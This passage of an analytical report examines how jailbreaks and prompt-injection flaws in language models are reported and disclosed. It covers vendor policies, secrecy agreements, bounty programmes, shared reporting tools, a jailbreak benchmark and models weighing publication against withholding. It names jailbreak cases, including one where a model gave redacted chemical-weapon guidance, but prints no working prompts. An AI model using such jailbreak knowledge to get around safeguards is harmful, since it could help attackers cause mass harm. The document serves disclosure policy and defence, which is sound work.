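Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for software makers, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Such a team might have helped Rivasseau, who had waited weeks that spring for a useful reply from the company.

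The announcements leave out most of what a researcher would want to know before sending anything, including any payment, any deadline for replying, and whether she may publish afterwards. Anthropic's earlier jailbreak programme, which researchers had to apply to join, required every participant to sign a non-disclosure agreement. If the new channel has the same condition, its reports would tend to score low for discoverability simply because the reporters had agreed to keep quiet.

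Anthropic will tell the government more than it tells the public. It promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify "appropriate government counterparts" and give them its new safeguards to test. It did not define "significant" or set a time limit. It also did not promise to notify other developers, although it had just shown that several of their models could do what Fable 5 did.

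It also promised to take part in a new vulnerability clearinghouse. The White House gave the Treasury 30 days in the executive order of 2 June to form this body with the NSA, CISA, the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help prioritise and distribute patches. If a jailbroken model finds a vulnerability in a bank's software, the clearinghouse could help get it fixed. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, and most of them have no patch that the clearinghouse could distribute.

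### The scale since the summer

Nobody seems to have published a revised or final version of the scale, and no other developer appears to have adopted it. Herzog welcomed it as a "first structure" and looked forward to further discussion, without promising to use it.

Anthropic may have used the draft scale in its September 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1. It wrote there that it had found no evidence of "a critical severity jailbreak", which matches the wording of the draft's top level, CJS-4. If Anthropic meant that level, the statement would be true even if testers had found several jailbreaks at CJS-3. The company also said that the new model's safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, before the stricter classifier, but were still more likely to trigger than those of its Claude Opus 5 model.

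## Where a report can go: vendor policies, secrecy agreements and shared reporting

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 offers no payment, but anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers may also tell other affected developers, and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. They have worse options for reporting jailbreaks of other companies' models, or jailbreaks that produce help with a biological weapon.

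### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues drew their sample from product lists that the market research firm Gartner publishes in nine AI categories. Merging entries for the same company left 264 vendors, from model developers to makers of data-science tools. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on the vendor's own site, on the main bug bounty platforms (where companies pay for reports of flaws), in security.txt files (where websites list a security contact) and through web searches.

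They found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors, or 36%. They acknowledge that they may have missed a few, but a researcher with a finding to report would probably miss those channels too. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 vendors offered little more than an email address. Model developers did much better than the rest, with only 8% lacking a channel.

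Of the 168 policies the researchers collected, 48 mentioned AI flaws, which is 18% of the whole sample. They divided the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted these by theme. Two of them sorted the same 100 units separately and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.816. (Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect.)

The shares that accept prompt injection (71%) and jailbreaks (27%) rest on far fewer policies, 10 out of 14 and three out of 11. If one more vendor had accepted jailbreaks, the second share would have been 36%. Most policies in the full sample don't mention jailbreaks, so although only about 1% accept them, the other 99% don't necessarily refuse such reports. The makers of the code editor Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection flaw although their policy doesn't mention AI. The safest reading is that vendors with a rule on jailbreaks usually exclude them.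 Even this may soon be out of date, because the researchers counted 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025.

A report can also reach a company that cannot act on it. Piao and colleagues recommend that deployers forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers whose model they use.

### Why developers leave jailbreaks out

Google's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing it fully "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI argued that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has also said that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers people to report them through its products.

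This is a reasonable argument against paying for every jailbreak. A bounty works best when the company can fix the flaw it paid for, and someone who knows one jailbreak can often produce many variants. But the argument doesn't justify leaving a researcher with a serious finding no way to describe it to someone who will reply. The point about the user's own session is weaker still, because a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon can harm people outside the session.

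Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject Google's claim that fixes take long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They and Google may mean different things by a fix, since a filter can stop similar attacks without removing the weakness. Either way, the people who build the filter need the examples.

The table lists the reporting routes at five large developers. The information comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account, except for the entry on OpenAI's content form, which comes from Longpre and colleagues' survey of reporting systems.

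| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Terms or response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks; general content form | Bounty participants need approval and must sign a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty for the same kinds of jailbreak; cyber channel for Fable 5 | Secrecy agreement for the bounty, none for the cyber channel |
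| Google | Thumbs-down button; form for unlawful content | No acknowledgement from the button; no guarantee of action from the form |
| Meta | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | No other route reported |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Safety email address | Automated reply to a report in October 2025 |

Barton-Cooper sent that October report himself. It included screenshots of a model giving step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, with the details redacted. He and Gleave also tried Google's two routes and found no place in either to explain how a jailbreak worked, rather than what the model had answered.

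They overstate the problem a little when they write that there is no safe way to disclose outside the bounties. OpenAI's content form got Rivasseau a quick reply. Google's exclusion is also narrower than it may sound, since Longpre and colleagues found that its bounty covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines. But neither OpenAI's form nor Google's bounty helps much with a weapons-related jailbreak in a Google, Meta or SpaceXAI model.

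### Secrecy without an end date

Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit that supports AI safety research. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Both would benefit from better terms for people who find jailbreaks, but they know the existing terms from experience.

Longpre and colleagues object mainly to the secrecy agreements. They quote Anthropic's bounty terms, which forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's terms read "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). Neither restriction seems to have an end date. Both companies are less strict about ordinary software flaws. Longpre and colleagues list their standard security forms among the nine systems, out of twelve,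 that allow public disclosure.

Joining a bounty also appears to remove a researcher's freedom to publish once a vendor has declined to act, a freedom that CERT/CC recognises. If Anthropic decides that her jailbreak doesn't qualify, she still needs its consent to discuss it. Hacker News users raised this objection to OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and one wrote that signing an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask".

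The agreements also leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer. If she finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT and reports it through Anthropic's bounty, Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the terms don't clearly allow her to tell OpenAI. This uncertainty therefore does the most harm for jailbreaks that affect the most products.

Their remaining complaint is that each developer grades reports against criteria it doesn't publish. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. This is clearer evidence of a conflict of interest than of biased grading, because nobody has had independent experts grade the same reports and compared the results. Barton-Cooper and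 Gleave propose an appeals process that would provide this comparison. An independent expert would review disputed grades, company leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened.

They also suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue for negligence. That is possible, but an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

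### The case for keeping quiet

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly, because someone could use it before the company blocks it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, partly to design explosives. Under their proposal, participants would keep prompts and harmful answers secret. They could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and the agreement would let them inform governments and other affected developers.

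A developer can defend keeping a jailbreak's prompts secret permanently if they could help someone kill a great many people. CERT/CC itself accepts indefinite withholding where lives are at risk, and if there is never a fix, the prompts may still be dangerous in five years. Secrecy about the fact that someone broke the safeguard is much harder to defend, because customers and governments could use that information and it gives an attacker little help. Forbidding a warning to a competitor is worse, because it leaves the same danger on the competitor's model.

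Strict terms also bind only the people who sign them, and many who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when the company may not pay.

Some finders set their own disclosure terms. If a vendor is unlikely to produce a fix in the agreed time, HiddenLayer, an AI security company, expects the vendor to post an advisory with possible mitigations, after which HiddenLayer may share the details. If a vendor hasn't acknowledged the report within 15 days, HiddenLayer publishes after 45 days. These terms suit software flaws, but it would be reckless to apply the 45-day rule to a jailbreak for chemical weapons.

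### Legal protection for testers

Many disclosure policies contain a safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. Some policies mention AI only to exclude it, however, so a safe harbour in a policy that mentions AI doesn't necessarily cover AI research. Testing for a jailbreak requires asking the model for things the developer's usage policy forbids. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that if the disclosure policy doesn't cover jailbreaks, the safe harbour may not clearly apply to the researcher.

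*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written by specialists in security, law and machine learning, proposed standard flaw reports and standard rules of engagement for researchers. With common rules, a tester would at least know in advance what she may do. US copyright law already has limited exemptions for research on protected systems, but copyright is unlikely to be the main concern for a tester who has obtained instructions for a weapon.

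No company can promise immunity from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues point out that possessing or submitting sexual images of children may be illegal, even as evidence that a model produces them. Only one of the twelve reporting systems they surveyed included any guidance on this.

### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, because a researcher whose finding affects several developers has to fill in a different form for each. The existing forms have 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the twelve systems accept anonymous reports. Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI developers. Security researchers tried early versions by writing up flaws they had already found.

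Someone using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool explains where to report the material and doesn't transmit the report. Otherwise, the user completes between six and 30 fields, and the tool produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. It also identifies likely recipients based on the model named, such as the developer, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents. The user chooses among them, and FLARE-AI sends the copies by email or directly into the recipients' systems. Users can also download the report and send it themselves, and by default FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

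Recipients of a report sent through the tool don't have to reply to it, act on it or keep it confidential. Several organisations have committed to accept such reports, but participation is voluntary. Someone also has to agree a publication date with all the recipients. A reporter who wants help with this can include CERT/CC, two of whose staff worked on FLARE-AI. Using the tool doesn't release a bounty participant from her NDA.

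According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the tool came out in July 2026. Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster responses.

### What developers tell one another

The large developers also have a private, voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed it in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), threats to the models and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve a filter or test their own models.

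Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Many-shot jailbreaking may have been among them. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members have since shared collections of jailbreaks and that this helped them improve their safeguards.

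A member that receives a jailbreak from an outside researcher could therefore warn five competitors, whatever the researcher's own agreement allows her to do. But sharing is voluntary, and the Forum hasn't said how often or how quickly members do it. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the Forum's full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how anyone would enforce it. Five of the eight companies in CERT/CC's April 2025 note belong to the Forum, but DeepSeek, Mistral, X and most deployers do not. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

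It defends confidentiality by arguing that companies will share less if sharing could lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It also warns against rules that would require a finding to be reported to a regulator once it is shared. Companies probably would share less under such rules. Still, the Forum could publish the number of jailbreaks that members shared each year without exposing any of them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for such figures.

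### How MLCommons divides its results

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, faces the same choices on a larger scale, because testing many jailbreaks on many models produces a collection of working attacks and a record of which models they work on. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that eleven known attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11% to 19% across eight models that anyone can download.

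MLCommons publishes its methods, an overall result for each model, and results for each type of harm averaged across all eight models. It withholds the prompts, the code and the identity of the attacks. Withholding the prompts also protects the benchmark, because a developer that knew them could train its model to refuse only those. Authorised auditors can see the full evidence under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

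Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. For weapons of mass destruction and similar threats, they don't expect ever to publish results for individual models. They scrutinised child sexual exploitation just as closely, but they plan to publish results for each model because child-safety experts told them this would help organisations that respond to such abuse. They will do so once they can give margins of error. At present they have only 24 test requests for each type of harm, and their automated judge makes too many mistakes.

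A company that uses one of the eight models can therefore learn how much the attacks weaken it overall, but not whether they make it more willing to help with weapons. The company loses useful information, though a figure based on 24 requests and an unreliable judge might have misled it. The developers had much less control over publication than they have under a bounty, because they could refuse only if the model's licence prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences did.

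### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over most of this work. It would be separate from the clearinghouse in the White House's June 2026 order, which is for software vulnerabilities. Researchers would submit jailbreaks year-round, and the organisation would check their identities and grade every report against one public standard. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay her from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

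This would settle the doubt about warning a second developer, and take the grading away from companies with an interest in the result. But a body that relies on developers for money and cooperation may find it hard to give them bad grades. A store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues mention the danger of collecting flaws in one place, which a tool that keeps no copies would avoid. Developers may also hesitate to join a scheme that notifies governments automatically, after what happened to Fable 5.

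The length of the embargo would be the hardest thing to agree on. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, urged companies in May to decide how long an embargo should last when a universal jailbreak affects "every API consumer", meaning every customer who builds on the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow "reasonable time to fix" and believe companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. If a company blocks the reported prompts in a week but a reworded version works the week after, the clearinghouse would have to decide whether the embargo was over and what to record as the time to fix.

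## When publishing the mechanism helps, and when withholding does

A clearinghouse, like a researcher working alone, would have to decide how much of an unfixed weakness to explain in public. In the cases so far, the answer depended mostly on whether attackers already knew about it, who could act on the information, and whether anyone was preparing a mitigation.

| Case | Did attackers already know? | Who could act? | Was a mitigation coming? |
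|---|---|---|---|
| SYN flooding, 1996 | Yes, attacks were under way | Internet providers, operating-system makers, server owners | Yes, within weeks |
| Cross-site scripting, 2000 | The older form yes, the link-based form unclear | Developers of nearly every interactive website | Developers could fix their own sites at once |
| DNS cache poisoning, 2008 | No sign that they knew Kaminsky's method | About 150 vendors, then everyone who ran a resolver | Yes, on an agreed date |
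| Spectre, 2018 | No sign of it | Makers of processors, operating systems and browsers; cloud companies | Yes, on a date that moved |
| Prompt injection, 2022 | No sign of it, but it was easy to find | Everyone who built on GPT-3 | None announced |
| Suffix jailbreaks, 2023 | They knew simpler jailbreaks | A few developers | Filters for the published strings |
| Inception and the second jailbreak, 2025 | Unclear | Eight companies | Unspecified changes |
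| Comment and Control, 2026 | Unclear | Makers of agents and the projects that used them | Partial repairs |
| Fable 5, 2026 | An unconfirmed suspicion | Anthropic | A filter, within three weeks |

CERT's decision to publish in 1996 was easy because attacks were already under way. The DNS vendors' decision to withhold details was equally easy. Cross-site scripting was a harder case because it was less clear what attackers knew, and there were too many developers to warn privately. Prompt injection is similar, except that the developers who read the warning had no reliable fix to apply.

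### Swire's two variables

Security specialists say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire argued that each slogan is right under different conditions, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He named the four combinations, based on whether disclosure helps each side a little or a lot.

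| | Attackers learn little | Attackers learn a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders gain a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| **Defenders gain little** | Public domain: publication changes little | Military: keep it secret |

Swire thought computer security differed from military security mainly because attackers can try again. A hidden minefield may stop an army that gets one chance to cross it, but someone attacking a firewall or a popular program can easily probe it many times and learn from each attempt, so secrecy soon stops protecting it. Language models are an extreme example, since anyone with an account can try hundreds of wordings in an afternoon.

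He also concluded that defenders gain most from publication when many third parties use the system, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to install a defence. These conditions fit LLM deployers very well but large developers less well, because a researcher can write to each developer privately, although nobody can order developers to act either.

The model is hard to apply precisely. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the paper "great" but pointed out that it only ranks its variables as high or low, and objected that what attackers learn is hard to estimate. Two people can therefore classify the same jailbreak differently, much as Anthropic and the White House would have done in June 2026.

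In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that AI researchers had imported conclusions from the debate over software vulnerabilities, where disclosure often favours defence, and that nobody should assume the same holds for AI. In their framework, whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent that misuse depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would discover the knowledge independently.

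Their warning covers a wide range of AI research, including work unrelated to product flaws. It still applies here, because disclosing a software flaw usually favours defence when it leads to a patch. If a patch is unlikely, publication has to help defenders in some other way.

### A rough threshold

A little arithmetic makes the tradeoff clearer. Let A be the number of successful attacks to expect in a given period if researchers withhold the mechanism, and B the number that publication would add if defenders did nothing. Let m be the share of all these attacks that defenders prevent because publication has informed them. Withholding results in A attacks, and publishing in (A + B)(1 − m). Publishing therefore reduces harm if

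(A + B)(1 − m) < A, or equivalently m > B/(A + B).

Suppose most attackers already know the technique, so 80 attacks would happen under secrecy (A) and publishing would add 20 (B). Publishing then helps if informed defenders prevent more than 20% of the attacks. If they prevent 30%, 70 attacks remain instead of 80. Now suppose the technique is obscure but easy to copy, so A is 20 and B is 80. Preventing 30% still leaves 70 attacks, but secrecy would have left only 20. Defenders would have to prevent more than 80% to make publishing worthwhile.

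These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured A, B or m for an LLM weakness. The DNS flaw gives some idea of how large m can be. By Faber's figures, administrators patched about 60% of the vulnerable machines in one group of servers within a month, but a patch was already available. Deployers who have to redesign an assistant will probably do worse, so publication is unlikely to pass an 80% threshold.

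### Time, severity and partial publication

Attackers can often use a published technique the same day, while defenders need time. If the figures in the first example are monthly, and defenders take three months to start preventing 30% of attacks, publication causes 60 extra attacks in those three months. After that there are 10 fewer attacks a month than without publication, so it takes another six months to break even. Publication does net harm if the weakness disappears after eight months because the developer retires the only affected model. But if the model's successors share the weakness, publication eventually prevents more attacks than it causes, which is a good reason to treat a class of vulnerability differently from a single instance.

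Publication breaks even sooner if attackers would have found the technique anyway. If they would have found it after three months, and defenders would still not have known about it, publication prevents 30 attacks a month from then on and breaks even after two more months.

Counting attacks also treats them all as equally harmful. If A is 80 and B is 20 again, but each added attack does ten times as much damage as the others, the threshold rises from 20% to about 71%. The added attackers may well be less skilled than those who would have found the technique themselves, which would lower the threshold. But for a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon, an average is a poor guide because a single added attack could outweigh everything else.

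The formula also leaves out who gets hurt. The total would look fine even if a large company prevented nearly all the new attacks on its assistant and a small charity prevented none of those on its own.

Perhaps the most important option omitted here is publishing only part of what researchers know. Suppose a general description, with no working prompts, adds 10 attacks to the original 80 and lets defenders prevent 25% of them. That leaves 67.5 attacks, fewer than the 70 left by full publication, even though defenders prevent a smaller share. Working prompts would have to help defenders a good deal to justify the extra attacks, and the jailbreak cases gave little reason to think they do.

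### What disclosure does to vendors

Economists have studied how publication changes vendors' behavior, which the threshold takes as given. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Ashish Arora and co-authors, models a planner acting in the public interest who sets how long a vendor has before the flaw becomes public. The vendor then chooses when to release its patch. Left alone, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the planner shortens the deadline to speed up the patch.

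The planner can shorten the deadline further if some users have a workaround that protects them without a patch. But workarounds can increase the total harm, because users who have them make things worse for those who don't. An early warning about prompt injection could have a similar effect, because a bank's security team can restrict its assistant the same afternoon, while someone using a chatbot at home may have no setting to change.

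Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to test how disclosure affects vendors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, they estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, expresses much the same result as a rise of nearly two and a half times in the "instantaneous probability" of a patch, which is the chance that a vendor patches a flaw at a given moment if it hasn't already.

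Flaws were not chosen for disclosure at random, so comparing publicly disclosed flaws with privately reported ones requires adjusting for other differences between them. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, used data released by Arora and colleagues to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and interpreted the raw curve as contradicting the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The curve and that belief could both be right. Arora and colleagues found that vendors patch severe flaws faster, so if finders also tend to report the worst flaws privately, private reporting will appear to lead to faster patches than it does.

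Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC did not handle. They suggested that CERT/CC's contacts and analysis might explain the difference. If so, finders have a reason to involve a coordinator even when they know whom to write to.

All of this concerns vendors who could write a patch and had to decide how soon. Publicity can also push a developer to block a jailbreak quickly, as it did in 2023, but the developer may only filter out the published strings. Some flaws can't be fixed until someone discovers a way to separate instructions from data, and a deadline can't force that discovery.

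### What disclosure does to attackers

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made the first attack more likely to come soon after the report, and attacks then spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The effect was greater when people were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because attackers choose moments when security staff are busy. The total volume of attacks did not change, but they came earlier in the life of the flaw.

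For an ordinary software flaw, an early attack is worse than a late one because fewer people have installed the patch. When a class of LLM vulnerability has no patch, waiting does less to protect people, so it might matter less if attacks came sooner. Publishing could still add attacks in the long run. Patches gradually end attacks on most software flaws, however they were disclosed, but nothing similar limits attacks while a class remains unfixed.

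### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Withholding achieves less if others are about to find the same vulnerability. Two reports from 2017 give quite different estimates of how often this happens.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND Corporation) studied about 200 exploits for flaws that their finders had kept secret from the vendors. It estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris) counted duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including browsers and Android. It estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two independent finders within a year.

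Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. RAND could usually detect a rediscovery only when the second finder made the flaw public, so it would have missed a spy agency or criminal who also kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues counted reports to vendors of popular products, which many people search with similar tools in the hope of the same bounty. Neither figure is a good estimate for an LLM weakness. Preamble's secret lasted four months before Goodside demonstrated the same weakness on Twitter, but a single case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

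The difference between these estimates matters more the longer a flaw has to stay secret. If RAND's annual rate stayed constant, outsiders would find about a quarter of the flaws within five years. At the rates in *Taking Stock*, they would find between 56% and 67%. A company that asks a researcher to keep quiet indefinitely is relying heavily on the lower estimate being right.

Secrets also get out without anyone rediscovering the flaw. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who study disclosure in open-source software, cite earlier work in which over 21% of flaws with CVE numbers were discussed publicly before a patch was available.

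### Are bugs found with LLMs already public?

By 2026, both estimates looked outdated. On 28 April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, software for running cloud services, asked whether embargoes still had a point. He posted the question, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), to oss-security, a public mailing list for people who maintain open-source software. Researchers with LLMs were flooding him with reports, and he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat a discovery made with an LLM. He also worried that the companies running these models trained them on users' prompts, so a bug discussed with a chatbot might later be revealed to someone else.

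Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) replied that the greater danger was parallel discovery, because a model that finds a bug for an honest researcher can also find it for a criminal. He concluded that people should consider such bugs "already publicly known". Two large projects had evidence of parallel discovery. Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, had seen several independent groups report the same bug during its embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that duplicate reports about the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, were arriving within the few days it took to merge a fix.

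Willy Tarreau (2026), another kernel developer, said he had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. He said he now leaves unneeded details out of his descriptions of code changes and releases the fix immediately, because users stay exposed for as long as he waits. Yves-Alexis Perez objected, in an exchange with Kroah-Hartman, that this hides security fixes from the people who package the software for others, so these packagers miss some of them.

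Embargoes also took a lot of work. Stanley said the next day that his team was handling so many private reports that it was breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were asking public chatbots to help write the fixes, which might leak the bugs. If he made reports public on arrival, far more people could help.

He also passed on arguments from colleagues who wanted to keep the existing system. They said that some business contracts promise the model won't learn from a customer's prompts, and that new data took around six months to reach a public model, much longer than OpenStack's 90-day limit on embargoes. They also said that running these models was slow and expensive, so anyone could repeat the discovery only in the sense that anyone with enough time and money could find any bug. Tarreau's experience weakens this last argument, since he thought a determined researcher could make the same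 discovery by running a small model several times.

The most useful figure comes from Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing program Samba and estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were reported more than once. That is well above either estimate from 2017, though he gave no time period and was plainly guessing. By his estimate, the other two-thirds were reported only once. Criminals, who don't file duplicate reports, may have known about some of these, but others may have been known only to the people who reported them.

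Bagnall saw a reason for companies to coordinate their patches even if secrecy before the patch was failing. LLMs also make it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so when one company patches first, users of another company's version are in more danger. DNS software makers chose a single release day in 2008 for the same reason.

ROI AI (2026), a company, made the fullest case against public reports. It argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. It had sent OpenStack about a dozen reports, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers had probably stopped answering bad reports, so their silence was weak evidence that the reports were new. ROI AI later said it would not have reported one serious bug if it had known that OpenStack would make the bug public. A project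 that publishes every report could therefore lose some reporters, though it already receives too many reports.

### The kernel's compromise

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wanted a simple rule that a security bug found by AI counts as public. Tarreau (2026), replying to him in *Documentation*, thought this was "only 99.9% true", since a skilled user might have guided the model to a bug it would not have found for others. But up to three people had been reporting the same bug within two days, and most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. Tarreau wanted to allow for rare exceptions but did not know how to word them.

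The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to identify a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". The rule went into the documentation for Linux 7.1 in May, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. The reporter should not publish the reproducer (the code or instructions that trigger the bug), but should mention that one exists and let the maintainers ask for it. Alan Coopersmith (2026) told the mailing list that the makers of three DNS servers seemed to agree with the kernel developers about embargoes, including the maker of BIND, who had kept Kaminsky's DNS flaw secret in 2008.

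The developers have good evidence for their rule, at least for the kernel, but it applies only partly to weaknesses in models. Any reader of a public report can help fix a bug in ordinary code, but outsiders can't repair ChatGPT or Claude, so publishing a jailbreak attracts far less help. The argument about parallel discovery applies better. If a widely available program generates a jailbreak automatically, other people with the program can probably generate it too, so a researcher shouldn't count on keeping it secret for long. Separating the description from the reproducer is also worth copying, though a good description of a jailbreak can give readers most of what they need to write a working prompt.

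### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The case for publishing the general mechanism of prompt injection is strong. Attackers have been able to read about it since 2022, so another clear explanation adds few attacks. There are too many deployers to brief privately, and many of them can limit the damage without a fix. Not all of them will, but because publication adds so few attacks, they don't need to prevent many to make it worthwhile.

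A private report with a deadline makes sense for a new route into a particular product, because the vendor is often the only party that can close it, and publishing it before it is fixed mostly helps attackers. Once the vendor has closed the route, or declined to, makers of similar products need to know the pattern, as with Guan's finding about coding agents.

Publishing a jailbreak is best compared with privately notifying every affected developer. Developers control most of the available defenses, so once they have the prompts, publishing the mechanism may prevent few further attacks. It still has some benefit, because deployers and people who run downloadable models can use it to screen requests. That small benefit may justify publishing a technique that is already circulating, but probably not one that is new and easy to copy.

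A developer may ignore a private notice. Evidence on patching suggests that vendors fix flaws faster under a credible threat of publication, and a researcher who promises never to publish gives up that pressure. She can keep some of it by telling the public that a named model's safeguard failed, without explaining how.

### An embargo with no fix in preparation

In Arora's model, the protected period is justified because the vendor uses it to produce a patch. The kernel team applies a similar idea quite strictly, starting its embargo clock only when a fix is available. It then normally delays release for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that companies can test the fix and roll it out. Before a fix exists, reports stay confidential, but developers are supposed to be working on one. On the private list that Linux distributors use to coordinate, the clock starts at the first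 message, whether or not there is a fix, and Greg Dahlman (2026) gave the limit as 14 days.

An embargo can still be useful when nobody has a fix to prepare. A researcher may need a few weeks to reach every developer, and the developers may need a few more to build filters and check whether their other models have the same weakness. These tasks can be finished, so if the parties agree at the start which of them the embargo is for, they can tell when it has served its purpose, even if a reworded attack succeeds the following week. OpenAI and Preamble don't seem to have made such an agreement in 2022.

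Once the useful work is finished, the only benefit of further secrecy is preventing the attacks that publication would add. That can be reason enough, particularly for the prompts behind a weapons jailbreak. But withholding for this reason is indefinite, and calling it an embargo suggests that the developer is close to a fix. Someone should revisit the decision if a duplicate report arrives or the technique turns up in an attack. Bachmeyer argued that when such evidence appears, OpenStack and similar projects should end the embargo and hurry the repair. Even when there is no repair to hurry, a duplicate report is evidence that secrecy is failing and that customers who rely on the safeguard may need a warning sooner than planned.

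## What an advisory should say when there is no fix

A warning about an unfixed weakness has to be useful to readers who have no patch to install. CERT issued such a warning in 1996, when it admitted that SYN flooding had no complete solution and told each group of readers what they could do. But readers of CERT/CC's April 2025 note on jailbreaks could not tell which services had changed. A better notice would need about a dozen fields, most of which ordinary advisories already have in some form.

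### The fields

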